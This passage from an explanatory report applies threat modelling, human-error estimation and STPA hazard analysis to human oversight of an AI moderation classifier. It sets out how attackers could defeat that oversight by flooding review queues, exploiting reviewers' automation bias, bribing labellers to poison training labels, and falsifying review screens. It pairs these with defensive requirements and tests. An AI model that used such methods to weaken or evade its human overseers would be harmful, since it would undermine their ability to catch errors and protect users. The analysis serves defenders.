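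| Repudiation | Does something forbidden and exploits poor record-keeping | A bribed overseer acts improperly and edits the logs |
| Information disclosure | Reads data without permission | Someone intercepts data on its way to the overseer |
| Denial of service | Makes the system unavailable | A flood of network traffic disables the oversight software |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights they should not have | The AI system gains enough rights to overrule the overseer |

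Bribery fits awkwardly under repudiation. A reviewer who clears a post for money may leave an accurate record and call the decision an honest mistake. Comparing reviewers' decisions on the same subject might expose that reviewer, but protecting the logs would not.

In one example of the model, a scanner at an eye clinic takes images of a patient's retina, and an AI system suggests a diagnosis and treatment. The doctors use these suggestions and also oversee the system.

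In the spoofing example, an attacker posing as the clinic's IT support emails a doctor, who reveals the login details for remote access. The attacker can then probably reach the oversight software and the stored scans. Ditz and colleagues count this kind of attack as a loss of confidentiality, and also as a loss of self-control because the system records the attacker's actions as the doctor's. The second label fits poorly, since the doctor still controls their own actions and someone else is acting in their name. The paper's suggested defences include training with simulated phishing, which achieved very little in the hospital trial described earlier.

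In the hypothetical tampering example, a patient wears contact lenses that look normal to the staff but change the AI system's output. This threatens the system's integrity and the doctor's epistemic access. The doctor would normally compare the suggested diagnosis with what the patient reports, and in the threat model this conversation is an important signal for oversight. But here the patient is the attacker, so the image and the reported symptoms come from the same dishonest source. Examining the eye again without the lenses would be a more independent check.

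The doctor in the clinic example also has a conflict of interest, because reporting the AI system's mistake may require admitting to having acted on it. Ditz and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of oversight. The supervisor in the moderation service has a similar conflict, because reporting a rise in missed posts could mean admitting that the threshold was too high.

### Where the threat model stops

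Ditz and colleagues' analysis of denial of service covers computers and networks, but not whether overseers have time to read the reports that users send them. Their diagram includes these reports and a boundary they cross, so it already shows the route that a flood of false reports would take. In the earlier example of 800 false flags, every server stays up, so a defender who followed their analysis would find no denial of service. Treating the reviewers' 300 daily checks as a limited resource, like a server's capacity, would close this gap in the analysis.

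Automation bias is harder to add to the threat model because the STRIDE types describe things an attacker does to a system, such as stealing a login or changing data. An attacker who waits for the classifier to make a mistake on its own and relies on reviewers to accept it does none of these things, so the threat model does not treat automation bias as a threat.

Ditz and colleagues propose six countermeasures: intrusion detection, encryption, network management, transparency about the system's components, staff training and red teaming. They call these a minimum set and do not test them. They leave each organisation to rate how easy each attack would be and how much damage it could do. The eye clinic would urgently need to rate attacks that take down the network, because the scanner can keep working without it. The clinic could then still examine emergency patients, but without effective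 oversight. It should decide in advance whether to use the AI system when the network is down.

### Whether a warning is noticed, understood and acted on

Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008) covers human attention, which STRIDE leaves out. It starts from the observation that people who are not security experts usually act because a message prompts them, which may be a warning, a notice, a status indicator, training or a policy. The framework is a checklist of what can go wrong between the message and the action.

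Suppose the review screen labels a post "possible incitement". The reviewer may not notice the label, or may notice it without knowing what it means or what to do about it. A reviewer who understands it may still ignore it because similar labels have usually been wrong, or because checking takes too long. A reviewer who decides to remove the post may press the wrong button, or be unable to tell whether the removal worked. A larger label would help only with the failure to notice it.

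Cranor cites an eye-tracking study in which most people visiting secure websites never looked for the lock icon in their browser. If users don't look for the icon, it matters less whether an attacker could forge it, which is what a conventional security analyst would ask.

The checklist also covers some errors of omission. If no message prompted the person to act, Cranor treats the missing message as at least part of the cause of the error, so a reviewer who never sees a post because the classifier did not flag it is an obvious case to investigate. The framework handles less well the case of a reviewer who pays close attention to a false reassurance and believes it.

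Cranor recommends using the checklist repeatedly. The designer lists every task that depends on a person, automates those that software can do better, then looks for likely failures in the rest and tries to prevent them. The designer may then find that people still perform worse than an automated tool that at first seemed too unreliable. Anthropic's decision to let a classifier handle most permission requests followed similar reasoning.

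In Cranor's framework, attackers can interfere with a message by blocking, hiding or forging it, or they can exploit predictable behaviour. In a study of passwords made of pictures of faces, knowing a user's race and gender greatly reduced the number of guesses needed. Reviewers who always work through the queue in the same order are also predictable. But Cranor says the framework is mainly about people who mean no harm, and that threat modelling may be better for finding weaknesses an attacker could exploit. She left it to future work to test whether the framework helps security engineers.

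Neither method therefore covers an attacker who exhausts an honest reviewer. A defender can cover this case by going through Cranor's checklist twice, first for chance failures and then for failures an outsider could cause.

### How HEART estimates human error

Human reliability analysis estimates how much more often a reviewer would err under pressure, which neither of the previous methods does. One of its simplest techniques is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jerry Williams proposed in 1985. Analysts have used it in nuclear power, healthcare, rail and other industries.

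The analyst first chooses one of nine general task types, each with a nominal probability of error. The probability is 0.55 for a totally unfamiliar task done at speed, and 0.02 for a routine, highly practised and rapid task that needs little skill. *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART* (Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues, 2021) gives the full list and applies the method to switching off power lines for maintenance.

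The analyst then chooses from 38 error-producing conditions, which are circumstances such as time pressure or a poor display that make errors more likely. Each has a maximum multiplier, *E*. The analyst judges what share of the maximum effect is present, *A*, from 0 to 1. The formula is

*error probability = nominal probability × product of [(E − 1) × A + 1] over all error-producing conditions*

An absent condition has an *A* of 0 and a factor of 1, so it leaves the error probability unchanged, while a condition at full strength multiplies it by *E*.

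### One review task before and during an attack

In this example, a reviewer decides whether flagged posts break the rules. We treat this as a routine task with a nominal error probability of 0.02. On an ordinary day, the reviewer is slightly short of time and a colleague checks most of the decisions. Then an attacker floods the queue and interferes with the review screen so that labels no longer have consistent meanings. The multipliers below are published values, but the values of *A* are invented.

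| Error-producing condition | *E* | *A*, ordinary day | Factor | *A*, under attack | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time to detect and correct errors | 11 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| Little or no independent checking | 3 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Inconsistent displays and procedures | 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| All conditions together | | | 3.0 | | 18.0 |
| **Error probability** | | | **6%** | | **36%** |

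A defender can use the table to compare remedies. Giving the reviewer the usual time again would reduce the 36% to 12%. Repairing the display would reduce it to 18%, and having a colleague check every decision would reduce it to 24%. On these assumptions, the supervisor should deal with the time pressure first.

The percentages depend heavily on the analyst's choices. An analyst could reasonably classify the work as a "fairly simple task performed rapidly or given scant attention", which has a nominal error probability of 0.09. The estimate under attack would then be 162%, which has to be capped at 100%. That description already includes haste, so adding time pressure as a separate condition would count some of the haste twice.

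HEART also gives one probability for all errors in a task. It does not distinguish between clearing a harmful post and removing a permitted one. An attacker usually wants only one of these errors, so a defender would have to measure them separately, for example with planted posts.

### How accurate the estimates are

*Estimating the impact of label design* (Aceves-Gonzalez, Caro-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) summarises a test by Kirwan and colleagues of HEART and two similar methods. The methods' estimates correlated with known error rates. Precision ranged from 60% to 87% and averaged 72%. HEART's best result was about 77%.

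This sounds better than it is, because Kirwan and colleagues counted an estimate as precise if it was within a factor of ten of the true rate. By that standard, a 6% estimate would be precise if the true rate were anywhere from 0.6% to 60%, a range that easily includes the 36% estimated for the attack. The sixfold increase may be more reliable than either percentage because it does not depend on the nominal probability, but it still depends on the multipliers and the analyst's judgement of *A*.

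Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, checked the multipliers against later research. They assessed about 25,000 papers, and 180 met their criteria, which included at least ten participants in each experimental condition and usable data on errors. They left 32 of HEART's 38 conditions unchanged, which is weaker support than it seems because they also kept multipliers when they found no new evidence about them. Williams invented HEART, and his company paid for part of the review.

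One of the six changes raised the multiplier for inconsistent displays from 1.2 to 3, based on a few studies. With the old value, the estimate in the example would be 20% instead of 36%. Bell and Williams also added two conditions that matter for reviewers, distraction (with a multiplier of 4) and time of day (2.4). People are least reliable at around 3 a.m., but time of day alone would not explain the much larger difference in the earlier night-shift example.

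The study by Aceves-Gonzalez and colleagues shows that the choice of condition can change the result. Eight experienced nurses assessed giving intravenous medicine in a simulated intensive care unit for newborns, with either confusingly similar labels or clearer ones. When the researchers treated poor labelling as a mismatch between the designer's and the nurse's understanding, the error probability was 133% (capped at 100%) with the similar labels and 51% with the clearer ones. When they treated it as an inconsistent display, the figures were 57% and 32%.

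Both calculations favour the clearer labels, which is plausible. But the researchers say their assessment cannot predict error rates in real hospitals, so the results do not show that nurses get half of all doses wrong. Some of the nurses also doubted the task type they had chosen, which assumes that staff have time to correct mistakes. That task type had a nominal error probability of 0.002 in the updated version of HEART used for the assessment, five times the 0.0004 listed by Aghaei and colleagues.

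Aghaei and colleagues tried to improve the judgements of *A* by asking experts how confident they were in each one. Their method gives more weight to confident judgements, which helps only if the confident experts are more often right. A moderation service would get better evidence by counting reviewers' errors on planted posts, with and without time pressure.

### Why 36% is not the chance that an attack succeeds

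HEART estimates how often people err when certain conditions are present. In an ordinary safety analysis, the analyst also asks how often those conditions occur. Suppose severe time pressure and an inconsistent display each occur by chance, and independently, on one shift in 20. They would coincide on only one shift in 400, and the average error probability over all shifts would be about 7%. An attacker who can create both conditions can raise reviewers' error probability to 36% whenever they choose.

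The estimate also leaves out repeated attempts. Even on an ordinary day, with an error probability of 6%, an attacker who submitted ten versions of a harmful post would have a 46% chance of getting at least one past the reviewers. This assumes the reviewers' errors are independent and nobody notices the pattern. *Human Behaviour as an aspect of Cyber Security Assurance* (2016), which proposes using HEART for security tasks, likewise warns that analysts must consider the combined effect of people doing many tasks.

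One attack can create several conditions at once. A flood of false flags leaves reviewers short of time and buries the true flags. HEART treats the second effect as a low signal-to-noise ratio, with a multiplier of 10. Adding this condition to the example with an *A* of only 0.2 would raise the estimate to just over 100%. The formula is therefore uninformative in the extreme conditions a determined attacker would try to create.

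Attackers also adapt. If the supervisor repairs the display, the attacker may put more effort into flooding, or bribe a reviewer. HEART does not cover bribery, because human reliability analysis deals with unintentional errors.

HEART is also poorly suited to automation bias, because none of its conditions describes misplaced trust in a machine. The closest may be unreliable instruments, but its multiplier is only 1.6, and it applies only if the unreliability is bad enough for people to notice. HEART's lowest error probability, 0.00002, is for responding to a system while an automated supervisor interprets the situation accurately. That figure no longer applies if an attacker falsifies the interpretation.

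This is a serious omission because many attackers want the overseer to do nothing. *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) even argues that a successful cyber-attack has to convince the operators that they don't need to intervene. That is too general, since the attackers in Poland succeeded by cutting the operators off, but it describes Stuxnet well.

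### Using the list without the arithmetic

A defender can still get a lot out of HEART by going through its conditions and asking which ones an outsider could cause or exploit:

| Condition | Maximum multiplier | What an outsider could do in the moderation service |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time to detect and correct errors | 11 | Cause it, by flooding the queue |
| Low signal-to-noise ratio | 10 | Cause it, with false flags |
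| Information that is too easy to suppress or override | 9 | Exploit it, for example if reviewers can dismiss a whole group of flags at once |
| Distraction or interruption | 4 | Cause it, if outsiders can contact reviewers during a shift |
| Little or no independent checking | 3 | Cause it indirectly, if a backlog leads the supervisor to drop second reviews |
| Time of day | 2.4 | Exploit it, by choosing when to post |

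The remedy depends on whether an attacker causes a condition or exploits an existing one. Limits on reports can stop an attacker from causing a shortage of time, but nothing can stop an attacker from posting at 3 a.m. The supervisor can only make that hour safer, for instance by hiding the posts that need the hardest decisions and leaving those decisions until morning.

The multipliers are only a rough guide to which conditions a defender should address first. Time pressure has one of the highest multipliers, yet Rosbach and colleagues found that it did not make pathologists follow wrong advice more often. Each multiplier is also a maximum, and an attacker may find a condition with a lower multiplier much easier to create.

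### How safety standards treat deliberate acts

Safety engineers usually leave attackers to security engineers, and have written this division into some of their standards. IEC's *Medical devices* (2020), or IEC 62366-1, sets out how manufacturers should make medical devices safe to use. Manufacturers must assess and reduce the risks of normal use, which includes honest mistakes. The same process can identify, but does not assess or reduce, the risks of "abnormal use", which is a deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and that the manufacturer cannot reasonably prevent through further changes to the user interface. The standard's examples of abnormal use include sabotage.

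The Johner Institute, which advises medical-device makers, describes this standard as assuming a "good user". The institute's example of abnormal use is a hospital technician who switches off a respirator's safety alarms because they are distracting. The act is deliberate, but alarm fatigue could easily be the cause. According to the institute, the manufacturer must still consider any reasonably foreseeable act of this kind under ISO 14971, the general risk-management standard for medical devices, even if the usability process does not cover it.

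Medtec China's *Why human factors terminology needs updating* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration limits abnormal use to abuse and sabotage, while the international standard defines it more broadly. Both allow manufacturers to disregard it in usability testing.

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for carmakers, makes a similar division. It covers hazards that arise without a fault in the vehicle's systems, such as when a driver-assistance system misjudges the road. Its scope includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, but the summary from ISS, Serbia's standards institute, lists cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use among the exclusions. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, quotes an example of such an action from the final draft, in which a driver uses a substitute hand to fool the check that their hands are on the wheel.

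This division is reasonable because carmakers have a separate standard for cybersecurity, ISO/SAE 21434, and a usability test with a few dozen honest participants would reveal little about sabotage. But these standards mostly distinguish honest users from dishonest ones, while the attacks described here often involve an honest user and a dishonest outsider. A driver's overreliance on a driver-assistance system may count as foreseeable misuse. If an outsider falsifies the display to encourage that reliance, the driver makes the same mistake, but the cause is now a cybersecurity threat, which ISO 21448 does not cover.

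IEC 62366-1 may apply more readily to attacks that deceive users. A doctor who trusts a falsified scan is trying to use the device properly, so the mistake seems to count as part of normal use, whoever caused it. A manufacturer could therefore include such cases in its usability tests, for example by showing doctors a scan that belongs to a different patient and checking whether the screen gives them a fair chance of noticing.

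## A hazard analysis of the moderation service, step by step

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method for finding failures of control, whether caused by a broken part, an honest mistake or an attack. It can therefore handle cases that combine these causes, such as an outsider deceiving an honest reviewer, which safety standards tend to divide. The *STPA Handbook* describes four steps. The analyst names the losses to prevent, draws who controls what, lists the decisions that could be unsafe, and works out why somebody might make them. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to AI models trained by trial and error, lists a fifth step, turning the results into safety requirements.

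In the following example, the job titles and all new figures are invented.

### Losses and hazards

A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the moderation service, the analyst might list three:

- L-1: A post that stays up leads to someone's injury or death.
- L-2: Lawful speech that the rules permit disappears from the service.
- L-3: Working for the service harms a reviewer or labeller.

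This choice affects everything that follows. An analyst who listed only L-1 would see nothing wrong with removing every post.

The hazards are states of the service that could lead to these losses:

- H-1: Users can see a post that incites violence (L-1).
- H-2: Users cannot see a permitted post (L-2).
- H-3: The service exposes people to threats, or to more disturbing material than they can safely handle (L-3).

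The analyst then reverses each hazard to get a constraint, such as "users must not be able to see posts that incite violence". The handbook also recommends constraints for when prevention fails, such as "if a post that incites violence appears, the service must find it and limit its spread". These constraints are especially important against attackers, who can keep trying until a post gets through.

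### Who controls whom

The next step is to draw the control structure, a model of who gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. It can include people, software and whole organisations.

| Controller | Controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior management | Supervisor | Budget, staffing, targets | Monthly statistics |
| Supervisor | Reviewers | Hourly quota, rules, order of the queue | Decisions, speed, results on planted posts |
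| Supervisor | Classifier | Threshold | Number of flags, length of the queue |
| Engineers | Classifier | Retraining, release of new versions | Test results based on labels |
| Labelling contractor | Labellers | Assignments, instructions, pay | Labels, trust scores |
| Classifier | Posts | Flag or pass | Text and images |
| Reviewers | Posts | Remove or keep | The review screen |

The structure does not assume that anyone obeys a command or that any feedback is true. It records only that a channel exists.

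According to the handbook, drawing the structure can be enough to reveal a flaw. Here, reviewers learn nothing about a post after they keep it, so someone who misunderstands a coded phrase may go on misunderstanding it for months. The engineers train and test the classifier on answers from the same labellers. The supervisor sees how many posts the classifier flags, but learns about the posts it missed only if users report them.

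### Decisions that could be unsafe

An unsafe control action is a decision or command that leads to a hazard in a particular situation. STPA has four forms, which are the columns of this table:

| Decision | Not given | Given | Too early or too late | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer: remove | R-1: A post incites violence and no reviewer removes it (H-1) | R-2: A reviewer removes a permitted post (H-2) | R-3: A reviewer removes an inciting post after it has spread widely (H-1) | Does not apply |
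| Reviewer: keep | R-4: A user appeals against a wrongful removal and no reviewer restores the post (H-2) | R-5: A reviewer keeps a post that incites violence (H-1) | R-6: A reviewer keeps a post before the thread that makes it a threat has loaded (H-1) | Does not apply |
| Supervisor: raise the threshold | T-1: False flags crowd out true ones and the supervisor leaves the threshold alone (H-1) | T-2: The supervisor raises it when inciting posts score just below the new level (H-1) | T-3: The supervisor raises it only when the backlog is already days long (H-1, H-3) | T-4: The supervisor keeps it high after the flood has ended (H-1) |
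| Supervisor: lower the threshold | T-5: A new kind of incitement gets low scores and the supervisor does not lower it (H-1) | T-6: The supervisor lowers it when reviewers have no time for more flags (H-1, H-3) | T-7: The supervisor lowers it before extra reviewers have started work (H-1, H-3) | T-8: The supervisor ends a temporary reduction while the incitement continues (H-1) |

The last column, which covers duration, does not apply to reviewers because each of their decisions is a single click. Duration matters for a threshold, which stays in force until someone changes it.

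Each entry describes the actual situation rather than what the person believes. An entry such as "A reviewer keeps a post that seems harmless" would mix the unsafe decision with one possible cause and might hide the others. The table also separates R-1 from R-5, because R-1 can occur without R-5. This happens when nobody opens a post, and better judgement would not have helped in that case.

The analyst should keep R-5 even though a second reviewer checks some decisions, because STPA covers the worst case, in which that safeguard fails too.

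T-1 and T-2 are opposite mistakes that lead to the same hazard, so no simple rule about raising the threshold would be safe. The supervisor needs to know which kinds of posts score between the old and new thresholds, but the control structure provides no feedback about this.

The analyst can turn every unsafe control action into a constraint. R-5, for example, becomes "reviewers must not keep posts that incite violence". This is useless as an instruction to reviewers, because it only amounts to telling them not to make mistakes. The analyst needs to know why a reviewer would keep such a post.

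### Why an unsafe decision can seem right

*Engineering for humans* (France, 2017) extended STPA with a model of the human controller. The analyst asks how the person chose the action, what they believed about the system, and how they came to believe it.

*STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016) works through the case of a driver who does not brake when a self-parking car fails to react to an obstacle. The driver may be wrong about the car's state, thinking the parking system is on when it has switched itself off; about its behaviour, expecting it to brake; or about the surroundings, not realising that anything is in the way. The analyst then looks for the source of each belief. For example, the driver may have missed the signal that the system had switched off, or seen it without understanding it.

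A driver with no false beliefs may still fail to brake, for example because they are waiting for the car to act or do not know that they can brake while the system is on. Uncertainty can also be safer than a false belief, because a driver who is unsure whether someone is behind the car may look.

For R-5, a reviewer may believe that the screen shows the current version of the post, perhaps because it does not show the age of its copy. After weeks of correct scores, a reviewer may believe that a low score means the classifier has read the whole thread. A reviewer who never hears what happened after similar posts stayed up may think a coded phrase is a joke. Even a reviewer who understands the post may leave it up to meet a quota or for money.

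France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, applied the extension to the crash of Air France 447 in the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot had switched off when ice blocked a pressure probe, and the flight controls had changed to a mode without stall protection. A review screen that showed a score of zero whenever the classifier was down could cause similar confusion, because a missing score would look like a low-risk score.

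More automation does not necessarily give people fewer ways to make mistakes. When a car's computer only steered, Green and colleagues found 42 unsafe control actions for the driver and 5 for the computer. When the computer also braked, changed gear, accelerated and watched for obstacles, they found 44 for the driver and 28 for the computer. These counts cover possible mistakes and don't measure how often drivers would make them.

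France's extension puts the person at the top of the control structure. *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control* (2024) argues that this suits someone who supervises a machine, but not a driver who shares control with one. Reviewers mostly supervise the machine, so this objection matters less here. But they also have a supervisor of their own, whose quota may be why they hurry. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (Harrington, 2025) extends the approach to managers and organisations.

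Harrington also uses four classes of scenario from a method that Thomas developed:

| What goes wrong | In the moderation service |
|---|---|
| The person has correct information but makes an unsafe decision | The screen shows an inciting post accurately and the reviewer keeps it |
| The person has wrong or incomplete information | The screen shows a harmless version of the post |
| The person decides correctly but the command changes or gets lost | The reviewer clicks "remove" and the server never receives the command |
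| The command arrives but does not have the intended effect | The server deletes the post but copies stay visible |

In the last two, the reviewer has done nothing wrong, so an investigation limited to reviewers' mistakes would miss the cause.

### Admitting deliberate causes

*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) proposed STPA-Sec, a version of STPA for security. Analysts who use it focus more on how the system's structure lets it enter a vulnerable state than on the threat that exploits that state. *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity* (Leveson, 2019) defines hazards and vulnerabilities the same way and counts intentional losses as well as accidental ones.

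Most of the analysis stays the same. A post that incites violence is just as dangerous whether the reviewer kept it by mistake or for a bribe, so R-5 needs no change. But when looking for causes, analysts following the handbook also ask whether an adversary could inject, forge, alter, intercept or read the command or feedback in question.

A defender who asks that question will easily think of a falsified review screen, but less easily of a bribe, because a bribed reviewer may have entirely accurate information. Harrington's version of the human controller includes the person's current goal, so a defender can also ask who could change that goal. To cover the other attacks, the defender can ask who could use up the person's time and who could profit from a mistaken belief the person already holds.

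*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* objects that STPA-Sec overlooks security problems that are not safety problems. How much this matters depends partly on which losses the analyst chooses. An analyst concerned only with L-1 and L-2 might ignore a leak of reviewers' names, but including L-3 brings the leak into the analysis.

### One scenario from each attack

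A loss scenario explains how an unsafe control action could come about and what would follow.

Automation bias can produce R-5. An attacker posts a call to violence, worded so that the classifier scores it as harmless. A user reports the post, and a reviewer opens it with the low score beside it. Low scores have been right for weeks, so the reviewer reads quickly and keeps the post (H-1). A reader acts on it, and someone gets hurt (L-1).

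Overload can produce R-1. The attacker causes 800 false flags a day, as in the earlier example, and reviewers have time for only 300 checks. They never open the flag on a post inciting violence. The supervisor's dashboard shows the accuracy of completed reviews, which is as high as usual, so the supervisor sees no reason to act. The post stays up (H-1) and leads to an attack on someone (L-1).

Corrupt labellers can cause T-5. The attacker pays two of the six labellers who cover one language to mark coded threats as harmless, which makes the majority label wrong on about 26% of those posts. The engineers retrain the classifier on these labels, and it learns to score such threats lower. The test labels come from the same six people, so the supervisor sees a good result and does not lower the threshold for that language. Threats stay visible (H-1) until someone carries one out (L-1). The engineers'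 decision to release the classifier was also unsafe and would have its own row in a fuller table.

Falsified information can produce R-5 even when the reviewer is careful. For example, the review software copies a harmless post, and the post's author then edits the original into a call to violence. The reviewer believes the copy is current and keeps the post. The software applies this decision to the edited version, which stays up (H-1) and could lead to the same result (L-1).

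### Two attacks at once

Suppose an attacker floods the queue with harmless posts that score just above the threshold. The supervisor raises the threshold, and false flags fall from 1,000 to 280. Reviewers can now open everything in the queue. But the attacker also has five inciting posts that score between the old and new thresholds, and the classifier no longer flags them (T-2). Users report the five posts. The review screen marks each one "below threshold", and reviewers tired after the flood take this to mean the posts are harmless (R-5).

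Separate checks could all give good results. A check for overload would find no unopened flags, because the supervisor has already shortened the queue. A test for automation bias on a quiet day might find that reviewers usually catch harmful posts with low scores. The engineers' test of the classifier at its old threshold would be accurate but out of date. The flood does its damage by causing a change in the threshold, which falsely reassures reviewers.

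Before raising the threshold, the supervisor could have someone check the 725 posts that would lose their flags, which include the attacker's five. A random sample of 50 would include at least one of the five only about 30% of the time. If the harmless posts are mostly near-copies, grouping them first could leave few enough posts to check them all.

### Requirements, owners and tests

A scenario is useful to the service only if somebody changes something because of it. Each requirement therefore needs an owner with the authority and budget to carry it out, and a test that could show it has not been met.

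| Scenario | Requirement | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | For posts reported as violent, the screen hides the score until the reviewer has recorded a first decision | Product manager for review tools | Reviewers keep no more than 10 of 100 planted inciting posts with low scores |
| Overload | Related accounts together take up no more than 30 of the 300 daily checks | Head of operations | In a drill with 800 false flags from related accounts, reviewers open at least 95% of the other flags the same day |
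| Corrupt labellers | People outside the labelling pool provide the test labels for each language | Head of data | Outside experts disagree with the majority label on no more than 2 of 50 posts about violence |
| Falsified information | A decision applies only to the version that the reviewer saw | Lead engineer for the review software | The software rejects all 100 decisions in a test where posts change before the reviewer decides |
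| Flood and automation bias together | A second person must approve any rise in the threshold after a check of the posts that would lose their flags, and the rise expires after 24 hours | Director of moderation | In a combined drill, reviewers remove at least 9 of 10 planted posts that score between the old and new thresholds |

The test for changed posts is close to conclusive for the cases it covers, because software that follows the rule should pass every time. The test for automation bias gives only an estimate. If reviewers really kept 15% of such posts, they would still pass about one time in ten.

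The labelling test separates honest labellers from corrupt ones much more clearly. Under the earlier assumptions, experts would disagree with an honest pool on fewer than one of the 50 posts, and with the corrupted pool on about 13. They would find those 13 disagreements only if the sample covers the subject the attacker chose.

The drills should use a copy of the queue, so that real posts do not wait while reviewers practise.

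### From a catalogue entry to a scenario, and beyond

A defender can start with an attack from a catalogue, such as the flood in MITRE's entry AML.T0046, place it where flags enter the queue, and follow its effects through the control structure. Reviewers leave posts unopened, which is R-1. The supervisor sees a long queue and raises the threshold, which may be T-2. The defender thus reaches the combined scenario from an entry that covers only wasted time.

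The defender can also start from a control loop and ask how someone could misuse it. The supervisor sets reviewers' quotas and sees how fast they work. Suppose each reviewer judges 100 posts in an eight-hour shift, or one every 4.8 minutes. For a month, an attacker fills a third of the queue with obviously harmless posts that take one minute each. The average time per post falls to about 3.5 minutes, and the supervisor raises the quota to 136 posts. When the easy posts stop, reviewers have about a quarter less time for each ordinary post than before.

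No catalogue entry described earlier covers this attack. The queue never overflows, and every statistic the supervisor sees is true. The service could prevent the attack by basing quotas on the time reviewers need for posts of similar difficulty.

### Published uses of STPA on AI

Researchers have applied STPA to several kinds of AI system since 2025. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that analysts can study the system around an advanced model even when nobody can fully explain how the model works internally. Likewise, none of the scenarios in the moderation example requires knowledge of the classifier's inner workings.

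Two other works concern people losing control of AI systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses the method to characterise what could lead to such a loss. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a constraint that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. This is a sensible goal, but without a measurable test like those in the table, nobody could tell whether an organisation met it.

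*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) discusses STPA for an AI tool that helps operators understand where leaking hydrogen is spreading. Like reviewers, these operators rely on software for information about something they may not be able to see directly.

These works show that STPA can be applied to AI, but it is harder to show that it prevents accidents. The handbook is the main source for comparisons with older methods. It reports that in every evaluation STPA found all the causes that traditional methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. But Leveson and Thomas, who wrote the handbook, also developed the method, and they give no figures for these comparisons. A method can also find more scenarios without finding the ones that matter most.

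In *Secure-by-design through Integrated Security, Safety and Human Factors*, Thron, Ki-Aries and colleagues (2026) combined STPA with human-factors methods and threat modelling, and applied them to an example specification from the defence sector. They identified important requirements by considering the analyses together. For example, they found security controls that would add to people's workload during urgent tasks. They judged the results by reviewing the requirements, so the project does not show how well those requirements would work in operation.

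### Objections and replies

Two teams may find different scenarios when they analyse the same service. Harrington warns that analysts without training in human factors may miss important causes, and offers sentence templates to help them. One template describes a person who must verify some input but rarely finds an error, and so skips the check to save time, which is one way automation bias can develop. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, also aims to help new analysts who get stuck and to give teams a way to look for gaps. Such aids make the results less dependent on individual skill, but a team that includes no reviewers may still misunderstand how reviewers work.

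No analyst can show that the list of scenarios is complete. The handbook calls the four forms of unsafe control action provably complete, but this applies only to the decisions the analyst has included. If the control structure leaves out appeals, for example, applying the four forms will not reveal unsafe decisions about them. The handbook also calls its own guidance on causes "almost surely incomplete". A reasonable reply is that catalogues are incomplete too, and that a drawn control structure lets other people see what is missing. The service should reopen the analysis after any incident that the analysis did not cover.

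STPA also gives no probabilities. Traditional calculations assume that failures are random, but the handbook argues that people and software do not fail that way. This argument is even stronger for attackers, who choose when and where to act. But a supervisor who can implement only two of five requirements still needs a way to choose between them. The handbook suggests ranking results by the losses they could lead to, which does not help when nearly all of them lead to L-1. The supervisor can use drills and planted posts to measure error rates, and HEART to make a rough comparison of remedies.

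A more practical objection is the amount of work involved. An analysis of automated parking alone identified up to 72 unsafe control actions, each of which may have several causes. But *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* points out that an organisation can start with its most serious losses. It cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement was made in hindsight, and Thomas co-wrote the account of the pilot, but the effort was modest for a company of that size. A small moderation service could begin with H-1 and the reviewer's two decisions.

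### Who takes the blame

In 2017, a nurse at a Tennessee hospital gave a patient the wrong drug, and the patient died. Harrington notes that the unit was badly understaffed and that the nurse, who moved between departments, had less experience of this work than a specialist. Prosecutors charged the nurse, but the managers responsible for those conditions did not face the same scrutiny.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, this person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

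Content reviewers are easy to blame because the service records their names beside their decisions. After the combined attack, the log might show only that a named reviewer left up a post that led to violence. A fairer record would also include the length of the queue, the time available, the version of the post and the score shown on the screen, and who changed the threshold.

Naming an owner for each requirement directs attention to people who can change the system. But an owner without a budget could become another convenient person to blame, so senior management should have to record any refusal to pay for a requirement.

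### The cost of watching reviewers

Several defences require the service to collect more information about its staff, including their results on planted posts, their working patterns and their decisions on particular subjects. These records could reveal who is ill, exhausted or struggling with disturbing material. An attacker who obtained them could find the hour of the night when reviewing is weakest, or the reviewer most likely to accept a bribe. Monitoring can therefore contribute to H-1 and H-3 as well as help prevent them.

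The handbook notes that some cars use sensors to detect drunk or inattentive drivers. A moderation service could similarly monitor its reviewers with webcams, but this would be very intrusive, and planted posts measure missed harm more directly.

Results for a whole shift are usually enough to detect fatigue and overload. The supervisor needs to know that reviewers miss more at 3 a.m., not which of them missed a particular post. Group results are much less useful for detecting bribery, because one corrupt reviewer may barely change the average. The service could keep individual records separately, delete them after a fixed period, and let investigators open them only when two people agree there is a specific reason. It should tell reviewers in advance what it collects and who can see it. Secret monitoring might catch a few more dishonest reviewers, but it would also discourage honest ones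 from reporting mistakes and threats.

### Changing the work before asking for more vigilance

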